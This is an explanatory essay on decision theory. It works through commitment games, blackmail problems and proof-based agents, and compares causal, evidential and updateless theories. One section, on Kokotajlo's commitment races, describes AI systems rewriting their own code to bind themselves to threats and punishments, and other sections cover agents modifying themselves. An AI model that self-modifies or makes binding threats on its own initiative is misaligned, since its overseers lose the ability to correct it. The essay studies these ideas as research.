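Calling the smaller game a Prisoner's Dilemma is also misleading, because the name suggests that both players would be better off if both cooperated. If both write 1, a dollar goes unclaimed, and either could take it without costing the other anything. Because 3 is odd, the game also has no equal split in whole dollars that uses all the money. It is a good model of who gives way, but it omits the split of 5 each that makes the original game's result look unfair.

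### How accurate the predictor must be

In the smaller game, let p be the chance that the agent forecasts a 2 when the human is going to write 2. If the forecast is right, the agent writes 1 and she gets $2. If it wrongly forecasts a 1, it writes 2, the sum is 4 and both get nothing. Writing 2 therefore earns her $2p on average, while writing 1 earns her $1 whatever the agent does. She should write 2 when 2p > 1, or p > 0.5. Gram_Stone derived the same threshold and compared it with Newcomb's problem, where a moderately accurate predictor is also enough.

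This p is different from the predictor's overall accuracy. Suppose 95 people in 100 write 1 and the predictor always forecasts 1. It is right 95 per cent of the time, but it is wrong about everyone who writes 2, and they all get nothing.

The derivation also assumes that the agent treats its forecast as certain. Suppose that 90 per cent of people write 2, and that the forecast is right 80 per cent of the time whichever number a person writes. Of the people forecast to write 1, about 69 per cent will actually write 2 (0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08)). An agent that knows this expects about $0.62 from writing 2 and a sure $1 from writing 1. It should write 1 regardless of its forecast, and then a mistaken forecast costs the human nothing.

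In the full game, the agent can be wrong in more ways. If she writes 9 and it forecasts a lower number, it asks for too much and both get nothing. Leaving aside forecasts of 10, writing 9 is therefore worth 9p to her. If she writes 5, a forecast that is too high does her no harm, because the agent asks for less. If its mistakes about people who write 5 are all too high, writing 5 is worth a sure $5, and she should write 9 only if p is above 5/9. If its mistakes are all too low and equally common for both numbers, writing 5 is worth only 5p, so she should write 9 at any accuracy above zero.

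One commenter suggested adding randomness to the agent's decisions and checking whether 9 was still the best number. Gram_Stone took this to mean a less accurate forecast, but an agent could also forecast perfectly and then sometimes write a random number. Suppose that it does so with probability e, and that each integer from 0 to 10 is then equally likely. Of these eleven integers, 11 − m are low enough to fit with a demand of m, so for m from 1 to 9 she earns on average:

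m · (1 − e · m/11)

Of these demands, 9 remains the best until e reaches about 0.65. The human therefore keeps her advantage even when the agent's reply is quite noisy, although her average payoff falls.

### Demands, ultimatums and commitments

This game is a whole-dollar version of the demand game that John Nash analysed in the early 1950s, in which two players each name a share and receive it only if the shares add up to no more than the total. That game also has too many equilibria. Nash reduced their number by assuming that the players aren't quite sure how much there is to divide.

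Let h be the probability that demands of x and y fit, which falls as x + y rises. The first player wants to maximise x · h and the second wants to maximise y · h. Asking for slightly more brings a small gain if the demands fit, but adds a small risk of losing the whole demand. The gain balances the risk for the first player when x times the rate at which h falls equals h, and for the second when y times the same rate equals h. Both can hold only if x = y. As the uncertainty shrinks, the demands approach 5 each. So a little doubt about the total favours an equal split, while a perfect forecast of one player favours 9 and 1, although the payoffs are nearly the same.

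In the 2015 thread, someone thought the closest match was the Ultimatum Game. In that game, one player proposes how to split a sum, say $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. An agent that knows the human will write 9 is like a responder who has been offered $1.

However, the predictor could also be the proposer. A responder who knows this can resolve to refuse anything below $9. The predictor foresees the refusal, offers $9 and keeps $1. An ordinary proposer wouldn't know about the resolution and would probably offer less, so both would get nothing.

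The commenters imagined God as the predictor, and one said that God might want to punish a responder who behaved like this. Another replied that God's payoff would then be the $1 plus his displeasure at the responder's success, which makes it a different game. The agent's payoff may also include more than money. If letting the human take $9 bothers it more than an extra dollar pleases it, it will write 2 instead of 1, and a human who knows this should ask for less. Many people in experiments reject very low offers in the Ultimatum Game, so if a human takes the agent's place, the dollar amounts may not be the whole payoff.

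A commenter also cited the economist Thomas Schelling, who explained how a bargainer can gain by visibly giving up options. For example, a house buyer might bet a third party a large sum that he won't pay above a certain price. A seller who learns of the bet can see that the buyer won't raise his offer, and has to accept it or lose the sale. The bet works only if the buyer can't cancel it and the seller hears of it before making a similar commitment. The commenter remembered Schelling's examples as mostly cases where a promise not to defect helps both sides, but the buyer's bet helps only the buyer.

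The human in the integer-sum game decides to write 9 without making a bet, and people in the thread disagreed about whether that was a commitment. One side said she had made a move, which is an ordinary part of playing a game. The other side said it was a commitment because it narrowed what the other player thought she might do.

The difference between a plan and a binding commitment would matter if the agent could write 5 and show it to her before she wrote her own number. If she had only planned to write 9, she could change to 5 and take $5, but if she had bound herself to 9, both would get nothing. In the original game she never sees the agent's number before writing, so a plan she is sure to carry out has the same result as a binding commitment.

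The commenters had a similar disagreement about a rock resting on a car's accelerator, which would beat any driver at Chicken. One thought the rock won because it was stupid, and another because it had nothing to lose. The opposing driver swerves because the car will go straight whatever happens, which fits both explanations. A person who wants the same advantage has to convince the other driver that she can't or won't swerve, and making herself stupid isn't an easy way to do that.

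### When both players commit

Near the end of the thread, someone asked whether the agent could do better by modifying itself to write 9 every time. If the human learned of this before choosing, she would write 1 and the agent would get $9. But if she had already committed to 9, the sum would be 18 and both would get nothing.

Daniel Kokotajlo described the general problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat, however unfair, if it expects resisting to be worse, and it makes threats when it expects them to work. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the other does. Reputation usually restrains this behavior, since a child who hands over lunch money invites more bullying, but Kokotajlo expects the restraint to fail when the stakes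 are high enough or reputations matter too little.

The integer-sum game can show how strong the incentive is. Suppose each player either commits to 9 or waits. Two players who wait settle on 5 each, and a player who waits gives way to one who has committed.

| | Other commits | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | (0, 0) | (9, 1) |
| Wait | (1, 9) | (5, 5) |

These payoffs have the same order as in Chicken. If the other player commits with probability c, committing earns an average of 9(1 − c) dollars and waiting earns 5(1 − c) + c. Committing is better whenever c is below 0.8. If both players commit with probability 0.8, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, but they collide 64 per cent of the time and each earns $1.80 on average, compared with the $5 each would earn if both waited.

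According to Kokotajlo, who comes first in such a race depends on what each agent has learned about the other when it chooses. An agent can therefore come first without acting earlier. In the Monday and Tuesday example, the human writes a day after the agent but still gets the first mover's $9, because the agent had learned what she would do before making its own choice.

Kokotajlo argues that although both agents would benefit from learning more before they commit, each gains by committing before the other has finished learning about it. Even clever agents that foresee the conflict may therefore commit while they still know little. He imagines two AI systems that each modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but that have slightly different ideas of what bullying is. When they meet years later, each finds the other's demands excessive.

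He suggests that one player might use the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, and the other the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of its largest possible gain. In the original integer-sum game, both solutions give $5 each. But suppose the first player has no use for more than $6. The Nash solution is still $5 each, because 5 · 5 is the largest available product. The largest possible gains are now $6 and $10, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives $3.75 and $6.25. If the first player follows Nash and insists on $5, and the second follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and insists on $6, the sum is $11 and they get nothing, even though neither was trying to take advantage of the other.

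Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could bind itself far more firmly than a person by altering its own code, and could more easily convince others that it had done so. It might also be harder to retaliate against. He describes his claims as strong but weakly held, and isn't certain the problem is big. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he was later glad that he couldn't bind himself to this.

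An updateless agent chooses its whole policy in advance, which is like making many commitments at once. An agent with limited computing power also has to decide how long to think about other agents before it chooses that policy.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a reply from April 2025 (ASI is artificial superintelligence), first argued that a party could resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other until it had committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and claimed only that the proposal might still stop a small overlap between two commitments from leading to disaster. In the integer-sum game, an agent that fixes its number without predicting the human's can't be led to write 1 by foreseeing her 9, but if she writes 9 anyway, the two may well collide.

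An agent could also try to make greedy demands unprofitable. If it foresees a demand d above 5, it could write 10 − d with a probability slightly below 5/d, and otherwise write 5 so that the deal fails. The human then earns slightly less than $5 on average from any such demand, so if she knows the agent's policy she should write 5. Against someone who writes 9 regardless, the agent gives way about 55 per cent of the time and earns about $0.55 on average, instead of the $1 it would get by always giving way. Against someone who sincerely thinks that 6 is fair, the deal goes through about five times in six. The agent still needs a view about what is fair, but a small disagreement no longer makes every deal fail. The policy deters only people who learn of it before they choose.

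### What remains of the 2015 dispute

Stating what the human knows settles the thread's argument over whether she is also a perfect predictor. Gram_Stone replied that the human knows only how well the agent predicts. If the agent always writes 5, she needs to be told its policy to avoid a collision, whereas a human who could simulate the agent would not. The difference doesn't affect the original game, which is why one commenter couldn't see its importance, but it matters a great deal to someone choosing which agent to send.

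The word "loses" was also ambiguous, because the agent's dollar can be compared with different amounts. One commenter said that the agent doesn't lose, because it ends up better off than before the game. That is true, but the agent also earns less than the human and less than it would from an equal split. Against a fixed 9, it could do no better.

Another commenter saw no controversy, because a believable commitment helps in any negotiation and there are easier ways to show this than inventing perfect predictors. The equilibrium analysis supports the commenter on the payoffs. But Schelling's buyer has to place a bet and make sure the seller hears of it, while the human only has to make up her mind. This gives her an advantage because the agent is good at finding out what she will do.

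Gram_Stone compares the human with DefectBot, a program that always writes 2 in the smaller game. DefectBot's number doesn't depend on the agent, so the agent should write 1 and take its dollar. The human writes 2 only because she expects the agent to predict her, and she would write 1 against a predictor that did worse than chance. Her number therefore depends on something about the agent, but not necessarily on how the agent would respond to a 2. An agent that always wrote 2 would get nothing if she would write 2 anyway, but would get $2 if she would learn of this policy and write 1.

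The specification should include which of these is true so that people can work out which agent earns more. Even if they agree on that, they may still disagree about whether an agent that has already foreseen the 2 has any reason to refuse, and whether its lower payoff is a fault in its decision theory.

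## Finding which part of the agent's design is being tested

The integer-sum game is a poor way to locate a fault in a decision theory, because several parts of the agent's design affect the result. The agent forecasts the human's number before it chooses, it picks a reply to that number instead of choosing a general policy, and it searches for proofs in a particular order. A programmer who knew only that the agent earned $1 couldn't tell which of these to change.

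*Splitting Decision Theories* observes that any two distinct decision theories give different answers in some set of thought experiments. Finding a problem that shows why they disagree is harder than finding one where they disagree. It requires something like a controlled experiment, which changes one part of how the agent decides while keeping its preferences, beliefs and options the same. Four problems from Soares and Fallenstein come close to this, though some need an extra comparison to identify a single fault.

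### Playing against a copy

In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that uses causal decision theory (CDT) holds fixed the probability p that its identical twin cooperates, so defecting always looks better by 1. Letting p vary with the agent's choice, while changing nothing else, shows that the fixed p is responsible for this result.

Suppose the twin matches the agent's move with probability q, whichever move that is. Cooperating is now worth 2q, and defecting is worth q + 3(1 − q), or 3 − 2q. Cooperating is better when 2q > 3 − 2q, which means q must be above 0.75. It is therefore better at the 90 per cent match discussed earlier, but at 0.7 it is worth only 1.4, compared with 1.6 for defecting.

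The threshold is one half because cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 whatever its twin does, while the twin's cooperation raises it by 2. Cooperation therefore has the higher expected payoff if the twin's probability of cooperating is more than 0.5 higher when the agent cooperates than when it defects. This difference is 1 for an exact copy, 0.8 for a twin that matches the agent's choice 90 per cent of the time, and 0 for an unrelated stranger. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, call the rule that links the two players' probabilities a dependence function.

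People can easily mistake agreement for dependence. Two strangers who each defect 90 per cent of the time will make the same choice 82 per cent of the time, which is above the 0.75 threshold. But neither stranger's choice is evidence about the other's, so under evidential decision theory (EDT) both should defect, as they should under CDT.

Soares and Fallenstein also describe an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict with 90 per cent accuracy whether it will cooperate. This gives a q of 0.9 only if the programmers cooperate when they foresee cooperation and defect when they foresee defection. If they would defect regardless, their accuracy would make no difference, and the agent should defect too.

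Many decision theorists think defecting is right even against an exact copy. Defecting gets the agent 1 instead of 0 if the copy defects, and 3 instead of 2 if the copy cooperates. On this view, cooperators do well because their copies cooperate, and each would have got more by defecting.

Soares and Fallenstein reply that nobody could have got the 3, because identical programs can't make different moves. A defender of CDT can answer that a deterministic agent can only take the act it does take, so every decision theory has to consider impossible situations. The dispute is then about which facts to hold fixed in those situations. A CDT agent holds its twin's move fixed and drops the fact that the programs are identical. Soares and Fallenstein would keep the programs identical and let the twin's move change, although they have no fully satisfactory formal rule for doing so.

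The result also depends on what counts as the agent. Soares and Fallenstein note that CDT requires someone to identify the agent's action in a causal model, which becomes difficult when an agent spreads itself over several machines. When one program runs on two machines, a CDT agent will cooperate with itself if the modeller treats the two outputs as a single action, and defect if the modeller treats them as separate actions.

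*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* tests the same part of CDT in a case where the agent could refuse to buy anything. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both think her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and she can predict the result of any randomising method available to the buyer.

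At least one box must contain $3, because the seller can't have predicted that the buyer would take both. A CDT agent therefore gives one of the boxes at least an even chance of holding the money, values that box at $1.50 or more, and buys it. But the box it buys holds $3 only if the seller was wrong, so on average the agent pays $1 for $0.75. The agent could have kept its dollar, so it didn't lose money because it had worse options than other buyers. The example depends on the ban on randomising, because an agent that could secretly toss a coin to choose a box would get $3 at least half the time and profit on average.

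### Superrationality

In *Metamagical Themas*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) argues that this reasoning can apply even when two players aren't copies. In 1983, for a column in *Scientific American*, he wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose once whether to cooperate or defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators received $3 each, two defectors received $1 each, and a defector who met a cooperator received $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each player would get $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all defected.

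Hofstadter reasoned that if logic settles the answer, all good reasoners will reach the same one, just as two schoolchildren in different states will agree on 507 divided by 13. Each player then only has to compare the $57 they get if everyone cooperates with the $19 they get if everyone defects. He calls reasoners superrational if they rely on one another to be rational, rely on one another to rely on this, and so on. A superrational player would cooperate even if the other players' answers were already in sealed envelopes, because changing their own answer would change what they should expect the envelopes to contain, even though it couldn't change the contents.

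Most of his friends didn't agree. Fourteen defected and received $43 each, and six cooperated and received $15 each. One of the defectors, Scott Buresh, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he guessed that about a third of the others would cooperate. He then calculated that he would do better by defecting. He used his own inclination as evidence about what the other players would do, but treated their choices as fixed when he made his own.

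This result suggests that intelligent people who receive the same letter aren't close enough to copies, but it doesn't refute the argument for exact copies. If one of the six cooperators had defected and nobody else had changed, that person would have received $39 instead of $15. Some of the cooperators also had other reasons. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. Researchers have to show that players reason similarly, including when a language model plays against a copy of itself.

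The mathematician Bob Wolf, a friend who defended defecting, invented another game that looks similar but tests something else. Each of twenty people may press a button and receive $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. A CDT agent that is sure the others will hold back will hold back too. Pressing can therefore reflect doubt about the others, so it doesn't reveal a mistake about copies. If each of the other nineteen independently has more than about an 11 per cent chance of pressing, the chance that all of them hold back is below one in ten, and pressing has the higher expected payoff.

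Playing with a copy isn't always an advantage. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* compares two games in which each player names heads or tails. Both players win the first game if their answers match and the second if they differ. Exact copies always win the first game. They can win the second game half the time if each tosses an independent coin, but never if even their random numbers are identical. Yet the games differ only in that one player's labels are swapped, which classical game theory treats as making no difference.

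A commenter replied that if the players could see they were numbered 1 and 2, they could use the numbers to choose differently. The post's author answered that the twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma then needn't make the same move either. Someone who gives the twins different names or information should therefore check that there is still a dependence between their choices.

### Mistaking evidence for control

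An EDT agent cooperates with its twin, so the twin game could make EDT look like the repair. The Evidential Blackmail problem shows what can go wrong with that. This is the earlier counterexample to EDT, in which an honest researcher who knows whether there has been a scandal asks a trading agent for $100 million. The table shows what happens to each kind of agent:

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
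|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | Gets the message, loses $100 million | Gets no message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Agent that would refuse | Gets no message, loses nothing | Gets the message, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

The scandal costs each agent $0.6 million on average. The other $99.6 million of the payer's losses goes to the researcher, and the payer gets nothing in return. An EDT agent pays because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal, even though paying can't prevent one.

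This counterexample needs an extremely good predictor. Suppose the researcher predicts the agent correctly with probability a, whether it would pay or refuse. An agent that would refuse can receive the message either because there is a scandal and he predicted correctly, with probability 0.004a, or because there is no scandal and he mistook it for a payer, with probability 0.996(1 − a). At 99 per cent accuracy, the second case is more likely. Given the message and a refusal, the chance of a scandal is only 28 per cent and the expected loss is about $43 million, so an EDT agent refuses. It pays only if the researcher's accuracy is above about 99.8 per cent.

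The threshold is so high because the scandal is rare. If scandals happened 20 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent accuracy would be enough. EDT's answers to Newcomb's problem and the twin game need only much weaker predictors, so someone who dismisses this example as far-fetched still has to deal with the other two.

EDT is easier to defend in more familiar cases. Suppose a gene causes both a disease and a desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent might give up smoking because smokers more often have the disease, although quitting wouldn't change its genes. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that an agent with enough self-knowledge would usually avoid this mistake. Once it notices its desire to smoke, it already has evidence that it carries the gene, and smoking adds no further evidence. That defence doesn't work for Evidential Blackmail, because the payment is linked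 to the scandal by the researcher's rule, not by a desire that the agent could notice in itself.

Another possible repair makes the diagnosis less certain. An EDT agent that chose its policy before any message could arrive would compare $100.2 million with $0.6 million and choose to refuse. The EDT agent's mistake therefore depends both on treating the act as evidence and on deciding after the message arrives. The smoking case separates these two causes. It involves no message, so choosing a policy in advance would not help an EDT agent that lacked self-knowledge.

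### Choosing acts or policies

In Counterfactual Blackmail, CDT and EDT agents that choose single acts pay the $100 million once the researcher has released his virus. An agent that uses policy selection instead compares the available policies, which are paying or refusing if the virus appears. It finds that refusing is better because the researcher would foresee the refusal, and only then uses its observation to look up what the policy prescribes.

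Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing policies can't do worse than choosing acts, because any way of reacting to observations is itself one of the policies to choose from. This is true on average, as calculated before the agent observes anything, but the agent can still do worse in particular situations. Once the virus is out, for example, an agent that refuses to pay loses at least $50 million more than one that pays.

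With a loss of exactly $150 million, as calculated earlier, and a researcher who misreads payers and refusers equally often, refusing is the better policy only if his error rate is below 40 per cent. More generally, he must attack payers more than one and a half times as often as refusers. The benefit of refusing depends on how much it reduces his chance of attacking. Suppose he is so cautious that he attacks only one agent in ten, regardless of whether it would pay. Refusing then loses $15 million on average and paying loses $10 million, even though he leaves nine in ten refusers alone.

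The attacker's own losses limit how often he will attack. He gains $100 million if the agent pays and loses $150 million if the virus activates, so if he cared only about the average, he would need to be more than 60 per cent sure of payment. Soares and Fallenstein make him very risk averse, so he must be surer still. If he knew that an agent would pay at random half the time, he would be deterred as well as by one that always refused. If he released the virus by accident, the agent that paid half the time would lose $125 million on average, while the one that always refused would lose $150 million. You can't see this option by looking only at single acts of paying or refusing.

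*Towards a New Decision Theory* gives a cleaner test of policy selection, a problem called counterfactual mugging, which Dai writes as a short computer program. An AI has $100 and somebody tosses a fair coin. On heads, the AI is asked to give up its $100. On tails, a predictor adds $10,000 to its balance if it predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. A policy of paying leaves the AI with nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while a policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way. But once the AI has seen heads, paying just costs it $100.

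Paying is the better policy as long as the predictor is right more than 50.5 per cent of the time. The AI is also asked for the money whether or not it would pay. A perfect blackmailer never threatens an agent that would refuse, so someone might endorse refusing without picturing the loss. Here, an AI that pays hands over $100 half the time and gets nothing back on those occasions. Someone who would refuse the blackmailer but keep the $100 may just have been objecting to blackmail, and may not accept policy selection in general.

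### Whether an agent would repair itself

An intelligent CDT agent that can see it does badly in these problems might rewrite itself, and Soares and Fallenstein agree that it would in some cases. They consider an agent that can modify itself at time 1. Someone copies it at time 2, each copy can modify itself at time 3, and the copies play a Prisoner's Dilemma at time 4.

At time 1, a CDT agent makes itself cooperate, because the change will pass to both copies and earn it 2 instead of 1. If it missed that chance, it would not make the change at time 3, because by then it regards the other copy as independent and making itself cooperate looks like a loss. Its preferences are the same at both times, but at time 3 it holds the other copy's action fixed. Soares and Fallenstein call the combination of an agent's preferences and its way of evaluating alternatives its optimization target, and conclude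 that a CDT agent's target drifts.

A CDT agent that can modify itself will want to stop this drift by committing to whatever policy CDT judges best at the moment of the change. Some researchers call the resulting theory "Son-of-CDT". An agent that follows it cooperates with copies made after the change and refuses blackmailers who read its code after the change, but it still treats anything that split off earlier as independent of its choices.

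The Retro Blackmail problem exploits this. The virus and the payments are the same as before, but the researcher now has the agent's original source code. The agent can modify itself after he obtains the code and before he decides whether to release the virus. He knows this, so he has to work out from the original code whether the agent will bind itself to refuse. Call that change the patch. The agent's losses, in millions of dollars, are:

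| | The original code would apply the patch | The original code would not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent applies the patch | 0 | 150 |
| Agent does not | 0 | 100 |

A CDT agent thinks its choice has no effect on which column it is in. If the researcher has concluded that the original code would not apply the patch, he will release the virus, and a patched agent loses $50 million more. If he has concluded that it would, the patch makes no difference. So the agent never gains by applying it. Since the original code and the agent reason alike, neither applies the patch, and the agent loses $100 million it could have kept.

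The problem has the same form as the twin game, with the agent's original code as the twin. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent certain the original would stay unpatched might pay $49 million to avoid being patched. If it thought the chance was one half, it would pay up to $25 million. An agent certain that the original would apply the patch would be indifferent and might apply it too, but any doubt would give it a reason not to.

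Surprisingly, a CDT agent turns down the patch even if it thinks of the patch before the researcher has stolen anything, because he will read the original code, not the patched version. For the same reason, choosing policies instead of acts doesn't help a CDT agent here if it evaluates them from a point after its creation.

### What the argument assumes

The researcher must decide from the original code alone. If he also inspected the current agent, or if the agent could prove to him that it had applied the patch, the patch would affect his decision and a CDT agent would apply it. Someone presenting the problem should therefore explain why the researcher can't check whether the patch was applied. For example, he might have an old backup but be locked out of the current system.

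The researcher must also have access to the original code. A CDT agent that foresaw the theft and could delete or encrypt the old copies would do so, because that would change what he could read. The code must also contain enough information to predict what the agent will do. An agent that has learned a great deal since it was built might act on information that isn't in its original code, and a researcher without that information could be wrong about the patch. Soares and Fallenstein avoid this difficulty by stipulating perfect prediction.

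These conditions narrow the problem but don't remove it. Soares and Fallenstein set out to refute the claim that a self-modifying agent will converge on a good decision procedure without help, which takes only one exception. They don't estimate how much money or safety such an agent would lose. That loss would depend on how many people have its old code and can use it to make predictions.

One response is that the agent could keep the commitments it would have wanted to make before anyone had its code, or even before it existed. It would then refuse the retro-blackmailer. But a CDT agent wouldn't adopt this rule by itself, for the same reason that it turns down the patch, so a designer would have to build it in.

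A designer who accepts CDT has good reason to do this, just as in Counterfactual Blackmail. A commenter on *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposed a general rule of this kind, that an AI do whatever its creator would have wanted in that situation. Another commenter suggested calling it "pass the buck" decision theory.

Reasoning from an earlier standpoint helps only if a single choice at that time could have affected both parties. The same comments describe two people who each design an AI. The two AIs will play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without seeing each other's code. If the designers would defect against each other, each has a reason to write an AI that defects, even if the two programs reason alike. Nobody chose both programs, so the AIs can't reach cooperation by imagining an earlier commitment. People who think the AIs should cooperate anyway need to explain how similar reasoning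 connects agents with no common origin.

Another response keeps CDT but changes the agent's beliefs about where it is. Cooper and colleagues study this idea in general, starting from Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent should perhaps give some probability to being the simulation. At even odds, taking one box has an expected gain of 0.5 · $1,000,000, because the agent causes the predictor to fill the opaque box if it is the simulation, and an expected loss of 0.5 · $1,000, because it leaves the other box behind if it is real. A CDT agent that cares about the real agent's money therefore takes one box, for a net expected gain of $499,500.

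The same calculation applies to Retro Blackmail, which isn't among their examples. Suppose the agent assigns probability z to being the researcher's simulation of the original code. Applying the patch prevents the attack and saves the real agent at least $100 million if the agent is the simulation, and costs at most $50 million if it isn't. A CDT agent should therefore apply the patch when 100z > 50(1 − z), which means z > 1/3.

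This would place the fault in the agent's beliefs rather than its decision rule. It works only if a simulated agent would care what happens to the real one, because a simulation that cared only about itself would have no reason to help. The researcher might also predict the agent without running anything like it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is certain to act as it does, whether or not that thing is a simulation. This is a more controversial view about beliefs.

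They prove that CDT then permits the policy an agent would have chosen in advance, provided the dependence between the agent and its predictors meets certain conditions. The dependence must at least be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the agent's probabilities never produces a sudden jump in the predictors' probabilities. They also note a limit that resembles Retro Blackmail. Without such uncertainty, if a predictor bases its prediction on someone's DNA at birth, CDT gives that person no reason at any later age to commit to taking one box.

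### Comparing the repairs

The four problems are more informative together than separately. In the table below, agents that choose policies do so before any message or demand arrives, but after the twin or the original code exists. The last row describes updateless decision theory (UDT) as its supporters intend it to work.

| Design | Twin game | Evidential Blackmail | Counterfactual Blackmail | Retro Blackmail |
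|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, choosing acts | Defects | Refuses | Pays | Turns down the patch and pays |
| CDT, choosing policies | Defects | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| EDT, choosing acts | Cooperates | Pays | Pays | Applies the patch |
| EDT, choosing policies | Cooperates | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| UDT | Cooperates | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

An EDT agent that chooses policies gives the same answers as UDT in all four problems. Soares and Fallenstein present logical counterfactuals as a necessary part of the repair, but these problems can't show that they are. Any argument that they are necessary has to use other problems, such as the smoking example or the agent that takes its best action only when cosmic rays disturb its hardware.

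The table also shows why a person can accept one of UDT's verdicts without the rest. Schwarz, a critic of functional decision theory, lists its recommendations to stay silent in the twin game, to let a secret out in a blackmail case, and to take one box in Newcomb's problem even when both boxes are transparent. Staying silent in the twin game requires only that the agent take into account the dependence between its choice and its twin's. Leaving a visible $1,000 behind requires the agent to follow a policy even though it can already see what each act would pay. Finding one-boxing absurd in the transparent case is therefore not in itself a reason to defect against a twin.

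A change in the set-up can confirm that a failure has the suspected cause:

| Problem | Component tested | What a failure would show | How to check the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin Prisoner's Dilemma | What the agent holds fixed when it considers another act | It treats a choice that depends on the same reasoning as independent | Replace the twin with an unrelated stranger. The agent should defect |
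| Evidential Blackmail | Whether the agent separates evidence from control | It pays for good news that the payment doesn't bring about | Let it choose before the message arrives. If it now refuses, reacting to the message was part of the cause |
| Counterfactual Blackmail | Whether the agent chooses acts or policies | It ignores how its response to a demand affects whether the demand is made | Use an attacker who releases the virus regardless. The agent should pay |
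| Retro Blackmail | Whether self-modification corrects what the agent holds fixed | It repairs itself only for predictions and copies made from its later code | Let the researcher read the current code. A CDT agent should now apply the patch |

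## Problems in which agents simulate or prove things about each other

If updateless decision theory (UDT) works as its supporters intend, an agent using it refuses both blackmailers and cooperates with its twin. To check this, someone has to write the theory as a definite procedure. Soares and Fallenstein give one in which the agent looks for mathematical proofs about its own program. This procedure handles the blackmail problems well, but an agent that reasons about its own program can reach absurd conclusions by valid steps, and extra computing power can leave it worse off.

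### UDT as a search for proofs

In this version of UDT, the environment is a computer program, E(), that returns an outcome. The agent's program, A(), sits somewhere inside it and returns a policy. The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is also rich enough to express facts about programs. Given a list of policies and a list of outcomes, the algorithm does the following:

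1. Take the best outcome on the list.
2. Go through the policies one at a time and check whether PA proves "if A() returns this policy, then E() returns this outcome".
3. Return the first policy for which there is such a proof.
4. If there is none, move to the next best outcome and repeat.
5. If no outcome on the list works, return whichever policy comes first alphabetically.

Soares and Fallenstein apply this algorithm to Retro Blackmail, leaving out the agent's chance to modify itself. The outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150, and the policies are Pay and Refuse. The algorithm first looks for a proof that Pay leads to 0. There is none, because an agent that pays gets blackmailed. It then tries Refuse. The instance of A() that the researcher reasons about would refuse as well, so he would never release the virus, and PA can prove that Refuse leads to 0. The algorithm returns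 Refuse without checking the other two outcomes.

Any proof about E() has to take account of every place where A() appears, so nobody needs to specify where the agent's copies are. Causal decision theory (CDT), by contrast, needs a modeller to mark the agent's action on a graph.

No program can always tell whether a proof exists, so no computer could run this algorithm, but it could still define the best policy. Chance is a more serious difficulty. In Thoma's boat example, PA can prove that staying at home leads to 100, but it can't prove that living on the boat leads to 200, because the boat may not be seaworthy. The boat is worth 110 on average, yet the algorithm would choose staying at home unless someone had already calculated that average and listed it as an outcome.

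### An agent that always returns "Low"

The algorithm can also give a wrong answer when the problem is deterministic and a proof exists for every policy. Suppose the policies High, Med and Low lead to outcomes 3, 2 and 1, and the agent's program always returns Low. We want the algorithm to report that High is the best policy available to this agent.

PA can easily prove that A() doesn't return Med. In standard logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false, so PA also proves "if A() returns Med, then E() returns 3". If the algorithm tries Med before High, it finds this proof and names Med as the best policy. If it tries High first, it gives the right answer only by luck.

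This failure occurs when the algorithm evaluates some other program. Soares and Fallenstein, citing work by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, explain that the algorithm does better when A() is the UDT algorithm itself. Suppose it returns a policy because PA proves that the policy leads to 3. The agent then follows that policy, so the first half of the if-then statement is true, and the outcome is 3 unless PA is inconsistent. So a proof that holds only because the agent won't follow a policy can't lead it to follow that policy.

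That is reassuring about one algorithm, but it doesn't explain what would have happened if the program that always returns Low had returned High. Soares and Fallenstein ask how complex a decision algorithm must be to count as an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count.

### The five-and-ten problem

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It knows its own source code and wants as much money as possible. It should take the $10, but some natural agent designs take the $5.

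Suppose the agent looks for a proof of what it would get from each note, and acts on the first pair of payoffs it proves. Let P be the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." If the search reaches a proof of P first, the agent takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first part of P is true. The second part is also true, in the same empty way as the statement about Med, because the agent doesn't take the $10. P would therefore be true if the agent proved it.

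By Löb's theorem, if a formal system such as PA can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can prove S itself. The agent's proof system can reproduce the reasoning in the previous paragraph, which shows that P is true if it is provable, so it can prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5, so it never learns that taking the $10 would have gotten it $10.

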